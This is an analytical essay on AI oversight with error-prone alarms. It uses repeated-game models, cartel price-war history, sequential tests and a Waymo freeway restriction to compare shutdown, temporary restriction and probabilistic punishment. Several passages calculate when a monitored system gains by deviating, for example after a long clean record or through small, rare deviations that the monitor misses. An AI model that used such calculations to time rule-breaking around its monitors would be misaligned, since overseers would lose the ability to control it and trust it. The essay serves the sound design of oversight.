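# Graduated sanctions or permanent shutdown when AI oversight gives false alarms

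## The problem: repeated oversight with an alarm that can be wrong

The human overseer of a long-running AI system must repeatedly judge whether it followed its instructions. The overseer usually cannot see this directly and relies on an alarm, such as a second model that reads the logs, an automated test, or a spot check by a person. These alarms miss some violations and occasionally sound when nothing has gone wrong, so the overseer must decide how to respond to an alarm that may be false. If every alarm leads to permanent shutdown, even a system that never breaks a rule will eventually be shut down because of a false alarm. But if alarms have no consequences, a system that can gain by breaking the rules has no reason to follow them.

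Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, described the same dilemma in law. A driver has an unlit headlight, and nobody can tell whether the bulb failed a minute ago or the driver never bothered to check it. Convicting the driver may be unjust, but an acquittal gives everybody else a reason to stop checking their lights. For a once-only crime such as murder, Rubinstein saw no way to avoid choosing between these two evils. When an offence can recur, the authorities can look at the offender's record, which allows many more policies.

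Economists developed the theory of such policies from the late 1970s on, mostly with firms in mind. Part of it concerns principals and agents, such as an employer who sees the results of an employee's work but not the effort behind them. *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (Radner, 1981) shows that if the two deal with each other often enough, they can come as close as they like to the cooperative outcome in an approximate equilibrium. The rest grew out of the study of cartels, whose members agree to limit output but see only a market price that also moves with demand. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this setting.

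### The model

Time is divided into periods, such as days or batches of tasks. In each period of normal operation, the system either complies or deviates, and the overseer does not see which. The alarm sounds with probability p (the false-alarm rate) if the system complied and with probability q (the detection rate) if it deviated. Both sides know the record of past alarms, and the overseer uses it to decide whether to let the system continue, restrict it for a time or shut it down permanently.

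*Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) applies a scheme of this kind to AI agents. The signals include logs, tool calls, test results, a monitor model's judgments and human review. The overseer either preserves the agent's access or steps in by asking for evidence, running the agent in a sandbox, retraining it or revoking its permissions.

The running example has these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
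|---|---|---|
| p | False-alarm rate: chance of an alarm in a period of compliance | 0.02 |
| q | Detection rate: chance of an alarm in a period of deviation | 0.5 |
| L = q/p | Likelihood ratio: how many times likelier an alarm is after a deviation | 25 |
| g | Deviation gain, in periods of normal operation | 2 |
| d | Discount factor: weight of the next period relative to this one | 0.95 |

A period of deployment in which the system complies is worth 1 each to the system and the overseer, and a period of restriction or shutdown is worth 0 to both. Deviating gives the system an extra g = 2, so a period of deviation is worth 3 to it. We don't need to assign a value to the overseer's loss from a deviation if we compare only rules under which the system does better by complying. The system then does not deviate, and the rules differ only in how much useful operation is lost.

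"Worth" here describes how the system chooses and implies nothing about feelings. The system acts as if it preferred more operation to less, and as if one deviation were as good as two extra periods of operation. This is a strong assumption about an AI system. If a system's choices do not respond at all to what happens afterward, the model does not apply to it, and no schedule of penalties will deter it.

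The model also holds p and q fixed, which not all work on oversight does. In an inspection game, the inspector decides how often to look. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) studies such a game between a model that solves tasks and a model that audits the solutions. It reports that a larger penalty for the solver lowers the equilibrium rate of auditing, while the rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Researchers who study inspection games call this the "paradox of penalties". With a fixed alarm that runs in every period, the overseer cannot respond by auditing less, so a heavier penalty does deter more.

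### Discounting and continuation value

With d = 0.95, the next period counts 95 percent as much as this one, the period after that about 90 percent, and a period fourteen steps ahead a little under half. We can read d as impatience or as the chance that the deployment continues for another period. If the overseer has a 5 percent chance each period of replacing the system for unrelated reasons, the relationship lasts 20 periods on average and the calculations are the same.

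Write u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on for what one side gets in successive periods. The value of the whole stream is

V = (1 − d) × (u₀ + d × u₁ + d² × u₂ + …).

The factor (1 − d) turns the sum into a per-period average, which puts the repeated game on the same scale as a single round (Manea, 2016, *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*). Uninterrupted compliant operation is worth 1, immediate shutdown is worth 0, and ten periods of operation followed by shutdown are worth about 0.40. One period of operation now is worth 0.05.

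The continuation value is the expected value, computed in this way, of everything that follows a given point. At the end of each period, the system's continuation value is V(quiet) if the alarm has stayed silent and V(alarm) if it has sounded. An alarm therefore lowers the system's continuation value by V(quiet) − V(alarm), and this gap is the only part of the penalty that affects the system's decision. A long restriction and a small chance of permanent shutdown deter equally well if they produce the same gap.

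### The incentive condition

Suppose the system is deciding what to do in the present period. If it complies, it can expect

(1 − d) × 1 + d × [(1 − p) × V(quiet) + p × V(alarm)].

If it deviates now and complies afterwards, it can expect

(1 − d) × (1 + g) + d × [(1 − q) × V(quiet) + q × V(alarm)].

Compliance is at least as good when the top line is no smaller than the bottom one. Most of the terms cancel, and what remains is the incentive condition:

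(1 − d) × g ≤ d × (q − p) × [V(quiet) − V(alarm)].

In words, the gain from deviating today must not exceed the extra chance of an alarm times the value lost after an alarm, discounted by one period because the loss comes later. Checking single deviations is enough, provided the condition holds after every possible record of alarms, because any longer plan of misbehaviour that produced a gain would contain a single deviation that produced one.

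In the running example, the left side is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, and d × (q − p) on the right is 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.456. The system must therefore lose at least 0.1/0.456, or about 0.219 on the per-period scale, when an alarm sounds. This equals just under 4.4 periods of operation. At that threshold, the certain gain of two periods' worth balances the 48-percentage-point increase in the risk of losing 4.4 periods' worth, starting next period.

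An alarm deters deviation only to the extent that deviating makes restriction more likely, which is why (q − p) subtracts an honest agent's chance of restriction. Liu's condition for blocks of tasks leaves out this subtraction. It allows the gain from deviating to be as large as the discounted chance of restriction after a deviation, multiplied by the agent's loss from restriction. The omission changes the result in Liu's own example. For a block of one task, the formula gives a 2/5 chance of restriction for one kind of deviation and 11/15 for another, while an honest agent produces each of the two possible signals half the time. An agent that chooses the first deviation is therefore less likely to be restricted than an honest one, so no penalty for that signal, however large, could deter it.

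An alarm can reduce the system's value by at most 1, because the overseer cannot push that value below 0 and a compliant system cannot get more than 1. With the running example's alarm, no penalty can therefore deter a gain above 0.456/0.05, or about 9 periods' worth. The true limit is lower, since false alarms keep V(quiet) below 1.

So far this section has treated the overseer's rule as fixed. An equilibrium is a pair of rules, one for each side, such that neither side could do better by changing its own rule alone. The usual version for games with a public signal is the perfect public equilibrium, which Levin (2006) sets out in *Repeated Games II*. Both sides act only on the public record, and their rules remain best replies to each other after any record, including those that should rarely occur. Levin compares the continuation values to the rewards and punishments that a principal promises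 an agent, except that no court enforces them. Both sides must therefore be willing to carry out each promised future. An overseer who can bind itself in advance, by law or in software, doesn't have to meet this requirement, and then only the system's incentive condition has to hold.

### Threats that nobody carries out, and threats that somebody must

Under perfect monitoring every action is visible, so p = 0 and q = 1. If the overseer threatens permanent shutdown after any deviation, the incentive condition becomes (1 − d) × g ≤ d, which holds whenever d is at least g/(1 + g). For g = 2 the threshold is 2/3, so the system complies at d = 0.95, where the threat would deter any gain up to 19 periods' worth. Since the system complies, the overseer never shuts it down, and both sides get the full value of 1. The overseer therefore has no reason to choose a milder threat. Green and Porter complained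 that incentives in earlier cartel models were "so perfect that the deterrent mechanisms are never observed", and attributed this to the assumption of certainty.

The problem with this arrangement is false alarms, not missed deviations. An alarm with p = 0 that misses half of all deviations halves the deterrent value of the shutdown threat, but 0.1 is still far below 0.95 × 0.5, so the system complies and the alarm never sounds. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which covers coordination failures in AI governance among other topics, analyses trigger arrangements of this sort. Its proposition assumes no false alarms, so the record stays clean as long as everyone cooperates, and it expressly leaves aside signals with false alarms.

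Let p be 0.02 again. A system that complies in every period will set off its first false alarm after 50 periods on average, and will then receive whatever penalty the rule prescribes. This is called punishment on the equilibrium path, because it happens even though everyone follows the rules.

Many people find it hard to accept that the better the rule works, the less evidence an alarm provides. If the system deviated in one period out of a hundred, about one alarm in five would be genuine. At one deviation in a thousand, it would be about one in forty. Under a rule that deters completely, every alarm is false, and the overseer, who understands the system's incentives, knows it. The overseer will therefore be tempted to ignore the alarm. But if it regularly did so, V(alarm) would rise to V(quiet), the right side of the incentive condition would fall to zero, and compliance would stop being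 the system's better choice. The firms in Green and Porter's cartel follow the same reasoning when they start a price war over a low price that they know came from weak demand. The overseer imposes the penalty to maintain deterrence, not because it believes the system deviated in that period, so in this model the penalty falls on innocent systems.

The overseer also loses from a shutdown, because both sides benefit from deployment. A fine, by contrast, transfers money from one party to another, so a mistaken fine is unjust but not wasteful. This difference matters a good deal for the theory. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, showed that a sufficiently patient principal and agent can come arbitrarily close to full efficiency even though the principal never sees the agent's actions. Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership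 Game with Discounting*, gave an example with two partners, neither of whom can see the other's effort, where every equilibrium falls short of efficiency by a margin that no amount of patience removes. They explain that someone whom others monitor imperfectly needs rewards in good times as well as penalties in bad ones. A principal can give up part of its own share to reward one agent, but two partners who both need rewards cannot do this for each other at the same time.

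An overseer with one AI system, as in the running example, behaves more like the partnership than the principal in this comparison, even though only one side needs watching. The overseer can offer only deployment, which both sides want, and could give the system more than full deployment only by letting it deviate now and then. If the overseer rules that out, every penalty destroys value instead of transferring it, and false alarms mean that deterrence always loses at least a certain amount of value.

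### Four answers

A rule can keep the system in the running example compliant only if an alarm reduces the system's payoff by at least 0.219. Several kinds of rule can meet this condition.

Permanent shutdown, which game theorists call a grim trigger, ends the deployment after the first alarm. Temporary restriction takes the system out of service, or cuts its permissions, for a fixed number of periods and then restores normal operation. Under rare but maximal punishment, each alarm has a low, fixed probability of triggering permanent shutdown and otherwise has no consequence. Graduated sanctions start mild, perhaps with only a warning, and grow heavier as recorded violations add up or become more serious.

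## The case for permanent shutdown

The grim trigger is the simplest of these rules to apply. Nobody has to count alarms, choose the length of a restriction or draw lots, and an outsider can easily check whether the overseer followed the rule. The penalty is also the heaviest in the model, because after an alarm the system loses everything it could still have gained.

An overseer who knows little about the system has good reason to want a heavy penalty. The running example sets the deviation gain at 2, but a real overseer would have to guess it, and a penalty based on too low a guess would fail to deter misbehavior. Shutdown also removes systems that would misbehave whatever the incentives.

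### What the rule costs and what it deters

Let V be the value of a compliant system that has not yet set off an alarm. The present period contributes (1 − d). With probability 1 − p the alarm stays silent and the system faces the same prospects again, and otherwise it gets nothing more. So

V = (1 − d) + d × (1 − p) × V,

which gives

V = (1 − d) / (1 − d(1 − p)).

In the running example this is 0.05/0.069, or about 0.725. Uninterrupted operation would be worth 1, so false alarms reduce the value by 27.5 percent. If we read d as the chance that the deployment continues, a deployment that would have lasted 20 periods on average now lasts 14.5. The loss depends only on p and d, so the overseer bears all of it even if the system would gain little by deviating.

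For the deterrent effect, put V(quiet) = V and V(alarm) = 0 into the incentive condition. The factor (1 − d) cancels, and the system complies if

d(q − p) ≥ g(1 − d + dp).

The left side is 0.456 and the right side is 0.138, so the condition holds easily. Shutdown would deter any deviation that gains the system up to about 6.6 periods' worth. With the gain at 2, it would still work if the alarm caught only one deviation in six. But under shutdown the system loses 0.725 when an alarm goes off, over three times the 0.219 that deterrence requires.

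No milder rule can deter a larger gain, provided that the system learns at the end of each period whether the alarm sounded. To see why, suppose some other rule keeps the system compliant whenever it runs. Let M be the highest continuation value the system ever has under that rule, and let D be the smallest loss per alarm that deters. At its best point the system gets (1 − d) now and at most M later, less an expected loss of at least pD from false alarms:

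M ≤ (1 − d) + d(M − pD).

The system also cannot lose more than it has, so D ≤ M. The two inequalities imply that D is at most (1 − d)/(1 − d + dp), which equals V. So whenever a milder rule works, shutdown also imposes a large enough loss. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5–6*, finds the same for two partners who see a noisy signal of their joint effort. A lenient grim trigger, which forgives a bad signal with some probability, can sustain cooperation only where the strict version can.

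The strongest point in favour of shutdown is that the overseer needs the whole threat if the gain is close to 6.6, so no milder rule would work. At a gain of 2, most of the threat is unnecessary, and the overseer loses more than it needs to with every false alarm.

### Patience makes the loss worse

A patient system has more to fear from permanent shutdown, so we might expect the rule to do best with patient systems. It does deter them from larger gains, but its value falls. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.5:

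| Discount factor d | Average deployment without shutdowns, in periods | Value V under the grim trigger | Loss per alarm needed to deter g = 2 | Largest gain deterred, in periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.847 | 0.463 | 3.7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.725 | 0.219 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.336 | 0.042 | 15.9 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.048 | 0.004 | 22.9 |

If false alarms come 50 periods apart on average, a deployment that would otherwise last about 20 periods has a moderate risk of being shut down by one. A deployment that would otherwise last 1,000 periods spends nearly all of that time shut down. V therefore tends to zero as d approaches 1, a limit Wolitzky also derives for the partnership.

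The largest deterrable gain, meanwhile, levels off at L − 1, or 24 periods' worth. Beyond some point, more patience increases the waste and adds almost nothing to deterrence. This is awkward for the overseer of a long-running AI system, who probably wants the deployment to last thousands of periods.

### Models in which the alarm is never false

None of this loss appears if p = 0, and several recent analyses of AI governance and AI agents make that assumption. In the notation used here, with the benefit of cooperation set to 1, the proposition in *The Tragedy of Productivity* shows that the threat of permanent mutual defection after an alarm sustains cooperation exactly when

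(1 − d) × g ≤ d × q.

The proposition also establishes that no other arrangement based on the public record can sustain permanent cooperation where this one fails, provided a defector cannot be held below what it would get when everybody defects. The author checked the proof with two programs, Lean and Dafny, so the result is right for the case it covers.

When p = 0, the grim-trigger condition above reduces to the same inequality, and the limit on the gain in the running example rises from 6.6 to 9.5 periods' worth. The gap widens with patience. At d = 0.999, the formula without false alarms implies that shutdown deters gains of up to about 500 periods' worth, but the true limit with p = 0.02 is 23.

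*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) similarly shows that a grim trigger sustains compliance with a contract if the players are patient enough. The proof relies on deterministic detection of violations. With a noisy signal, players patient enough to keep the contract could still lose most of its value to mistaken punishment.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a higher-stakes case, in which two countries agree to pause frontier AI development. If monitoring reveals that one country has secretly resumed, the other restarts its own programme. In the model, monitoring never gives false alarms, and a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter a breach. Gan acknowledges that false alarms would require a richer model and could make agreement harder.

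In the model, cooperation at month 18 of the pause is worth 1.044 to each country after monitoring costs, compared with 1 for an open race. A finding that restarts the race lowers each country's payoff by 1.5. If the countries acted on false findings as they would on true ones, a 3 percent chance of a false finding during the review period would wipe out the gain from agreeing.

### Keeping shutdown permanent but requiring more evidence

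A defender of shutdown can accept all this and reply that the overseer acts on too little evidence. A single alarm at a 2 percent false-alarm rate is weak grounds for an irreversible step. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) develops this reply. In the paper's repeated games, the players agree to choose among actions with certain frequencies but see only the actions taken. Each player keeps testing whether the others' record fits the agreement, and everyone switches permanently to punishment once a test rejects it. The overseer in the running example faces the same statistical problem, since a compliant system should set off the alarm in 2 percent of periods.

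An ordinary significance test would not help here. If researchers check their data after every few subjects and stop once the result is significant, they will eventually find an effect that does not exist. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, recall that a critic in the 1950s called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion". They survey anytime-valid tests, whose error bounds hold however often the overseer looks and whenever it decides to stop.

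The main tool is the e-process, which is easiest to understand as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets each period against the hypothesis that the system complies. If the system does comply, the odds are fair and no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large gain is evidence against compliance. Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that if the system complies, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An overseer who shuts the system down only when the wealth reaches 20 will therefore wrongly shut down at most 5 percent of compliant systems, however long they run, whereas the grim trigger eventually shuts down all of them.

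If the overseer knows q, the best bet multiplies the wealth by the likelihood ratio of each observation. An alarm multiplies it by 25 and a quiet period by 0.5/0.98, or about 0.51. The average factor under compliance is 0.02 × 25 + 0.98 × 0.51 = 1, so the bet is fair. Capitaine and colleagues' test estimates the frequencies from the record so far and bets on those, without assuming that players know how an opponent would deviate.

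AI developers can already use related tests to stop agents in the middle of a task. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) converts the scores that a verifier model gives to an agent's steps into a rule for ending runs that are likely to fail. On one question-answering dataset, the researchers allowed the rule to stop up to 40 percent of successful runs. It stopped 31 percent of them and 78 percent of failing runs. A cutoff on the raw scores stopped 84 percent of failing runs but also 60 percent of successful ones. A failure here is a wrong answer, and the penalty is the end of one run, so the experiment supports the statistical method but not the deterrence argument.

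It also shows that estimating the odds can cause a method to exceed its error limit. A version that used estimated odds with a form of Ville's inequality did so on two of the three datasets in the main comparison. Sadhuka and colleagues avoid this problem by using runs with known outcomes to set the threshold, and find that a few hundred are enough. An overseer would need comparable data from a system known to have complied. If the overseer believed the false-alarm rate was 2 percent but it was actually 3, the gambler's expected wealth would grow by about 24 percent per period even though the system complied, and the 5 percent bound would no longer hold.

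Statisticians are adapting the method to such conditions. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) requires the bound to hold for every process that a model allows, which would suit an overseer who knows only a range for p. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies e-processes to audits in which the auditor chooses each test based on earlier results. The threshold 1/α can also be stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives a lower one for an overseer who fixes the length of monitoring in advance, though the error bound may fail if monitoring runs longer.

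### What the two versions of the test guarantee

With the anytime-valid test, a cooperating player keeps at least a share 1 − α of the agreed payoff. For α = 0.05, this raises the value of compliance in the running example from 0.725 to at least 0.95. The drawback is slower detection. Under a condition given by Capitaine and colleagues, the average time to detection can be at most about 7.4 periods with the running example's payoffs. If a system deviates in every period from the start, the test detects it after about three periods on average, well within that limit. Deviating is then worth about 0.43 to the system, less than half the value of complying.

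But the guarantee covers only stationary deviations, in which the system behaves the same way in every period until the overseer catches it. After 100 periods of compliance and the expected two alarms, the gambler's wealth has shrunk to about 0.04. If the system then starts to deviate in every period, the wealth can reach 20 only after at least seven more alarms, which takes about fifteen periods on average. When the system begins this plan, the plan is worth about 1.5 to it and compliance is worth at most 1, so a good record gives the system an incentive to deviate.

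A system can also gain from small stationary deviations. If it deviates in one period out of ten, its alarm rate rises only from 2 to 6.8 percent, and the test would typically take well over a hundred periods to detect the change. To cover such cases, the theorem requires more patience and establishes only an approximate equilibrium, in which a player may still gain a little by deviating.

Capitaine and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which divides the game into batches of fixed length. After each batch, it compares that batch's observed frequencies with the agreed ones. A good record in earlier batches no longer offsets later deviations, so the result covers deviations of any pattern. The strategies also remain approximate best replies after all but a small fraction of records, whereas the anytime version is only a Nash equilibrium, which guarantees this only at the start.

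The batch version no longer has the bound on false punishment. Each batch brings a new chance of error, so a wrongful, permanent punishment eventually happens with probability one, as under the ordinary grim trigger. On average, though, it happens late enough that sufficiently patient players lose little.

The proof's requirement that players be "sufficiently patient" is severe. For two players with two actions each and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula requires batches of more than 1.1 million periods and a discount factor that corresponds to an average horizon of at least 180 million periods. These are sufficient conditions, so shorter batches may work in practice, but the theorem does not cover a deployment of ordinary length.

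Capitaine and colleagues describe a choice between statistical soundness and strategic robustness, and suggest the anytime version where fairness or risk aversion matters most. The incentive condition explains why the overseer in the running example cannot have both. To deter every deviation after every record, each alarm must carry a penalty of at least 0.219, including one that follows a long clean run. A test that lets a good record outweigh new alarms keeps wrongful shutdowns rare by suspending that penalty, and a system that can read its own record will detect when the penalty is suspended.

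## The case for temporary restriction

In the running example, each alarm has to reduce the system's value by 0.219 to deter deviation, but permanent shutdown reduces it by 0.725. The overseer can come much closer to the required reduction by taking the system out of service for a fixed time and then restoring it. Every alarm carries the same penalty, so a long clean record does not lower the expected penalty for later deviations, whereas under the anytime-valid test it does. A false alarm interrupts operation for only a few periods.

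### A cartel with price wars but no cheating

Green and Porter worked out this rule for a cartel whose members restrict output to keep the price high but cannot tell whether a low price comes from secret overproduction or weak demand.

The firms agree in advance on a trigger price and the length of a price war. While the price stays at or above the trigger, they all keep to the restricted output. If it falls below the trigger, they all switch to the output they would choose without an agreement, which economists call the Cournot output. The price war lasts for the agreed number of periods, whatever happens to the price. The firms then return to the restricted output until the price falls below the trigger again.

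A firm deciding whether to produce a little more weighs the extra profit now against a slightly higher risk of a price war. In equilibrium the two balance, so no firm overproduces and weak demand triggers every price war.

| In the cartel | In oversight |
|---|---|
| Restricted output | Compliance |
| Secret extra output | Deviation |
| Market price below the trigger | Alarm |
| Weak demand | Cause of a false alarm |
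| Price war of fixed length | Restriction of fixed length |
| Return to restricted output | Return to normal operation |

In Green and Porter's model, recurrent price wars help hold a cartel together, although the paper says economists had usually taken them as evidence that a cartel was fragile. Similarly, oversight of an AI system may be effective even if the system spends a few weeks a year under restriction.

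The comparison is imperfect in two ways. First, the firms cannot single out a suspect, so they punish the whole industry, while the overseer of a single system knows which system to restrict. If many copies shared one alarm, the overseer would be in the cartel's position. Second, each firm in a price war is acting in its own best interest, given what the others do, but an overseer loses useful work during a restriction and may be tempted to end it early. A later section discusses this problem.

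### The shortest restriction that deters

Suppose a restriction lasts T periods, and let V be the value of a compliant system in normal operation. After an alarm the system has to wait T periods for the same prospects, so its continuation value is dᵀ × V. This gives

V = (1 − d) + d × [(1 − p) × V + p × dᵀ × V],

and therefore

V = (1 − d) / [1 − d + d × p × (1 − dᵀ)].

An alarm reduces the system's value by (1 − dᵀ) × V. In the running example, 1 − d is 0.05 and d × p is 0.019.

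| | Five periods | Six periods |
|---|---|---|
| dᵀ | 0.774 | 0.735 |
| 1 − dᵀ | 0.226 | 0.265 |
| V | 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.019 × 0.226) = 0.921 | 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.019 × 0.265) = 0.909 |
| Loss per alarm | 0.226 × 0.921 = 0.208 | 0.265 × 0.909 = 0.241 |
| Loss needed | 0.219 | 0.219 |

The restriction has to last at least six periods, since five are too few. This is longer than the required loss of 4.4 periods of operation because the system discounts later periods and would have lost some of them to other false alarms anyway.

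With a six-period restriction, false alarms reduce value by 9.1 percent relative to uninterrupted operation, compared with 27.5 percent under permanent shutdown. A system that always complies works for 50 periods on average and is then suspended for six. Six periods is slightly longer than necessary, and if the overseer could set the length at 5.33, the value would rise to 0.917. A suitably small chance of permanent shutdown would achieve the same value.

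The advantage over shutdown grows with patience:

| Discount factor d | Shortest restriction that deters g = 2 | Value with that restriction | Value under permanent shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 periods | 0.914 | 0.847 |
| 0.95 | 6 periods | 0.909 | 0.725 |
| 0.99 | 5 periods | 0.912 | 0.336 |
| 0.999 | 5 periods | 0.909 | 0.048 |

A temporary restriction takes away only about as many periods as deterrence requires, and that number is roughly the same however long the deployment lasts. This is the main reason to prefer it when an overseer wants a system to run for thousands of periods.

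A restriction can also be partial. Suppose the overseer withdraws only some permissions, so that the system keeps half its normal value and cannot deviate while restricted. The restriction then has to last 15 periods instead of six, because the system must lose about the same total amount either way, and V is 0.915. But a partial restriction can keep essential services running, which may matter more to the overseer than the small difference in V. If the system could still deviate while restricted, the overseer would need a further penalty for that.

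### Rarer alarms, longer restrictions

The calculation so far assumes a fixed alarm. In practice, a monitor often produces a suspicion score, and the overseer chooses the cutoff above which the alarm sounds, much as the cartel chooses its trigger price. A higher cutoff produces fewer false alarms but also fewer detections, so the restriction after each alarm has to be longer.

To see how this works out, suppose the scores follow a bell curve and a deviation shifts the whole curve up by 2.05 standard deviations. A cutoff with a 2 percent false-alarm rate then catches half of all deviations, as in the running example. Other cutoffs give these results:

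| False-alarm rate p | Detection rate q | Shortest restriction that deters | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 5 periods | 0.823 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 6 periods | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 7 periods | 0.946 |
| 0.005 | 0.30 | 9 periods | 0.966 |
| 0.001 | 0.15 | 25 periods | 0.986 |

The stricter cutoffs do better here because a very high score is much stronger evidence of a deviation than a moderately high one. But when a cutoff is strict enough to push the false-alarm rate below about 0.0005, the monitor catches too few deviations for even a permanent restriction to deter them.

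I am wary of the bottom rows because they depend on the shape of the extreme tail of the curve. An overseer would need many thousands of periods of known compliance to measure a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. At the cutoff that gives this rate, 85 percent of deviations would also pass without a response, which is acceptable only if the system responds to incentives.

Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, studied the same choice from the cartel's side. When the firms choose the best combination of trigger price and price-war length, they generally produce more than the quantity that would maximize their joint profit in a single period. They accept lower profit in normal times because this weakens the temptation to cheat, which allows fewer or shorter price wars. The noisier demand is, the further above that quantity they may have to produce.

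An overseer could do something similar by permanently withholding a few permissions that are tempting to misuse but not very useful. If this lowered the value of normal operation by 2 percent and cut the deviation gain from 2 to 1, a restriction of three periods would be enough. V would then be about 0.930, higher than the 0.909 with full permissions.

### The railway cartel of the 1880s

Economists have tested the theory on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast. The cartel, which was legal at the time, hired a manager, Albert Fink, who announced the official rate. According to a lecture by Ellison, Fink paid people to count the railway cars leaving Chicago. The members therefore knew how much each railway shipped, but not whether it had secretly offered customers a lower rate. This reverses Green and Porter's model,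 in which the price is public and output is secret, but the problem of inferring cheating from a noisy signal is the same.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used 328 weekly observations from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railways had switched between collusion and competition. He estimated a demand equation and a pricing equation together. Great Lakes ships competed with the railways except when ice closed the route, and these closures helped him separate changes in demand from changes in the railways' behaviour.

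Porter identified price wars in two ways. He first relied on newspaper reports, then treated the state of the cartel as unknown and used a statistical model to infer it from prices and quantities. The second version fitted much better. Lee and Porter (1984), in *Switching Regression*, developed a method for cases like this, where the record of who was colluding when is unreliable. They too found that the railways had reverted to noncooperative behaviour and that prices fell significantly when this happened.

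Ellison gives average rates of about 28 cents per hundred pounds in cooperative weeks and 16 cents in price wars. Ellison's lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition*, classify about 28 percent of weeks as price wars. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) lists Porter's estimates by year, which total 82 weeks of price war, or 25 percent. There were no price wars in 1880 or 1883, but they took up half of 1881 and half of 1885. The cartel returned to high prices after each one.

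Green and Porter's theory requires price wars to come in unbroken spells and to follow suspicious signals, so two distinct price levels are not enough to confirm it. Ellison (1994) tested both requirements in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*. He let each week's demand depend on the previous week's, and let the chance of a price war depend on the current state of the cartel and on possible warning signs.

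The price wars came in unbroken spells. Ellison's estimates imply that a cooperative week had about a 2.7 percent chance of being followed by a price war, and that a price war lasted 14 or 15 weeks on average. Porter had estimated that a 1 percent price rise reduced demand by only 0.8 percent, which was puzzling because a cartel facing such customers should have charged more. Ellison's re-analysis put the figure at 1.8 percent, which suggests that the railways charged close to the monopoly price while they cooperated.

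The evidence on what set off the price wars is weaker. Ellison found that unexpected changes in demand made a price war more likely, and that an unusually large market share for one railway may have done so too. The effects were only marginally significant, as might be expected with between 8 and 11 price wars in the data. Mariuzzo and Walsh later traced the price wars to unexpected movements in New York grain prices, which no railway controlled. If they are right, the price wars were largely false alarms in the sense used here.

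A more serious problem for the theory is that the triggers Ellison estimated were too weak to deter cheating. A railway that cut its rates could win a lot of extra business while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points. He also found signs that some railways secretly cut rates. Perhaps Fink was too slow to start price wars, or he used a better signal that Ellison's data do not capture. The case is good evidence that cooperation can survive repeated temporary punishment, but much weaker evidence that the punishment deterred cheating.

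*The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports a laboratory experiment that raises a different doubt, because permanent price wars described the participants' behaviour better than temporary ones.

### Waymo's cars and the California freeways

Regulators already place partial restrictions on AI systems. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways but still allowed them to carry passengers on city streets. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both the company's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit.

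The department was responding to real incidents, not a false alarm. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes cars repeatedly driving into active construction zones, and a video of one trying to pass a police traffic break. The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

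This was the second halt of the year. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that Waymo had itself paused freeway driving in May, after several cars entered sections closed for construction, and had begun to restore it by late July. The new restriction still appears to be in force in early December 2026.

The case shows that a regulator can withdraw one risky permission and leave the rest of a service running, but it provides little evidence about deterrence. A car that misreads a construction zone needs better software, and keeping it off the freeway won't help unless the company uses the time to fix the problem. Any incentive to do so comes from the business Waymo loses while the restriction lasts. The firms in Green and Porter's model, by contrast, have nothing to repair, so the passage of time is enough.

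### Paying the price

A weakness of a fixed restriction is that the system can calculate the expected loss from a deviation and deviate when the gain is larger. With six periods of restriction, the expected loss in the running example is about 2.2 periods of operation, which deters a deviation for a gain of 2 but not for a gain of 3.

One answer is that a large enough gain outweighs any penalty in this model, including permanent shutdown, which a system would risk for a gain above 6.6. A temporary restriction can also deter smaller gains if it is long enough. Deterring a gain of 3 takes a restriction of ten periods, which lowers V to 0.868, still well above the 0.725 under shutdown. But the restriction has to be long enough to deter the largest gain the system is likely to meet, even if such opportunities are rare, and the overseer bears the loss from the extra periods after every false alarm.

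This answer is less convincing if the overseer does not know the largest gain from deviating. Suppose the overseer assumes a gain of 2 and sets the restriction at six periods, but every deviation is worth 3. The system will then deviate whenever it is in service. It will set off an alarm after two periods of work on average, spend six out of service, and start again. This is worth about 1.14 to the system, compared with 0.909 for compliance.

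Such a system would soon be identifiable from its alarm record, because a compliant one works for 50 periods between alarms. But a fixed rule imposes the same six-period restriction after the twentieth alarm as after the first.

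## The case for rare but maximal punishment

A system that deviates at every opportunity will deviate again after each six-period restriction. To remove such a system without shutting down every system that sets off an alarm, an overseer can respond to each alarm by shutting the system down permanently with a fixed probability and otherwise letting it continue without restriction. If the probability is 24 percent, a system that deviates in every period lasts a little over eight periods on average, while a compliant one lasts about 209 if only a false alarm can end its deployment.

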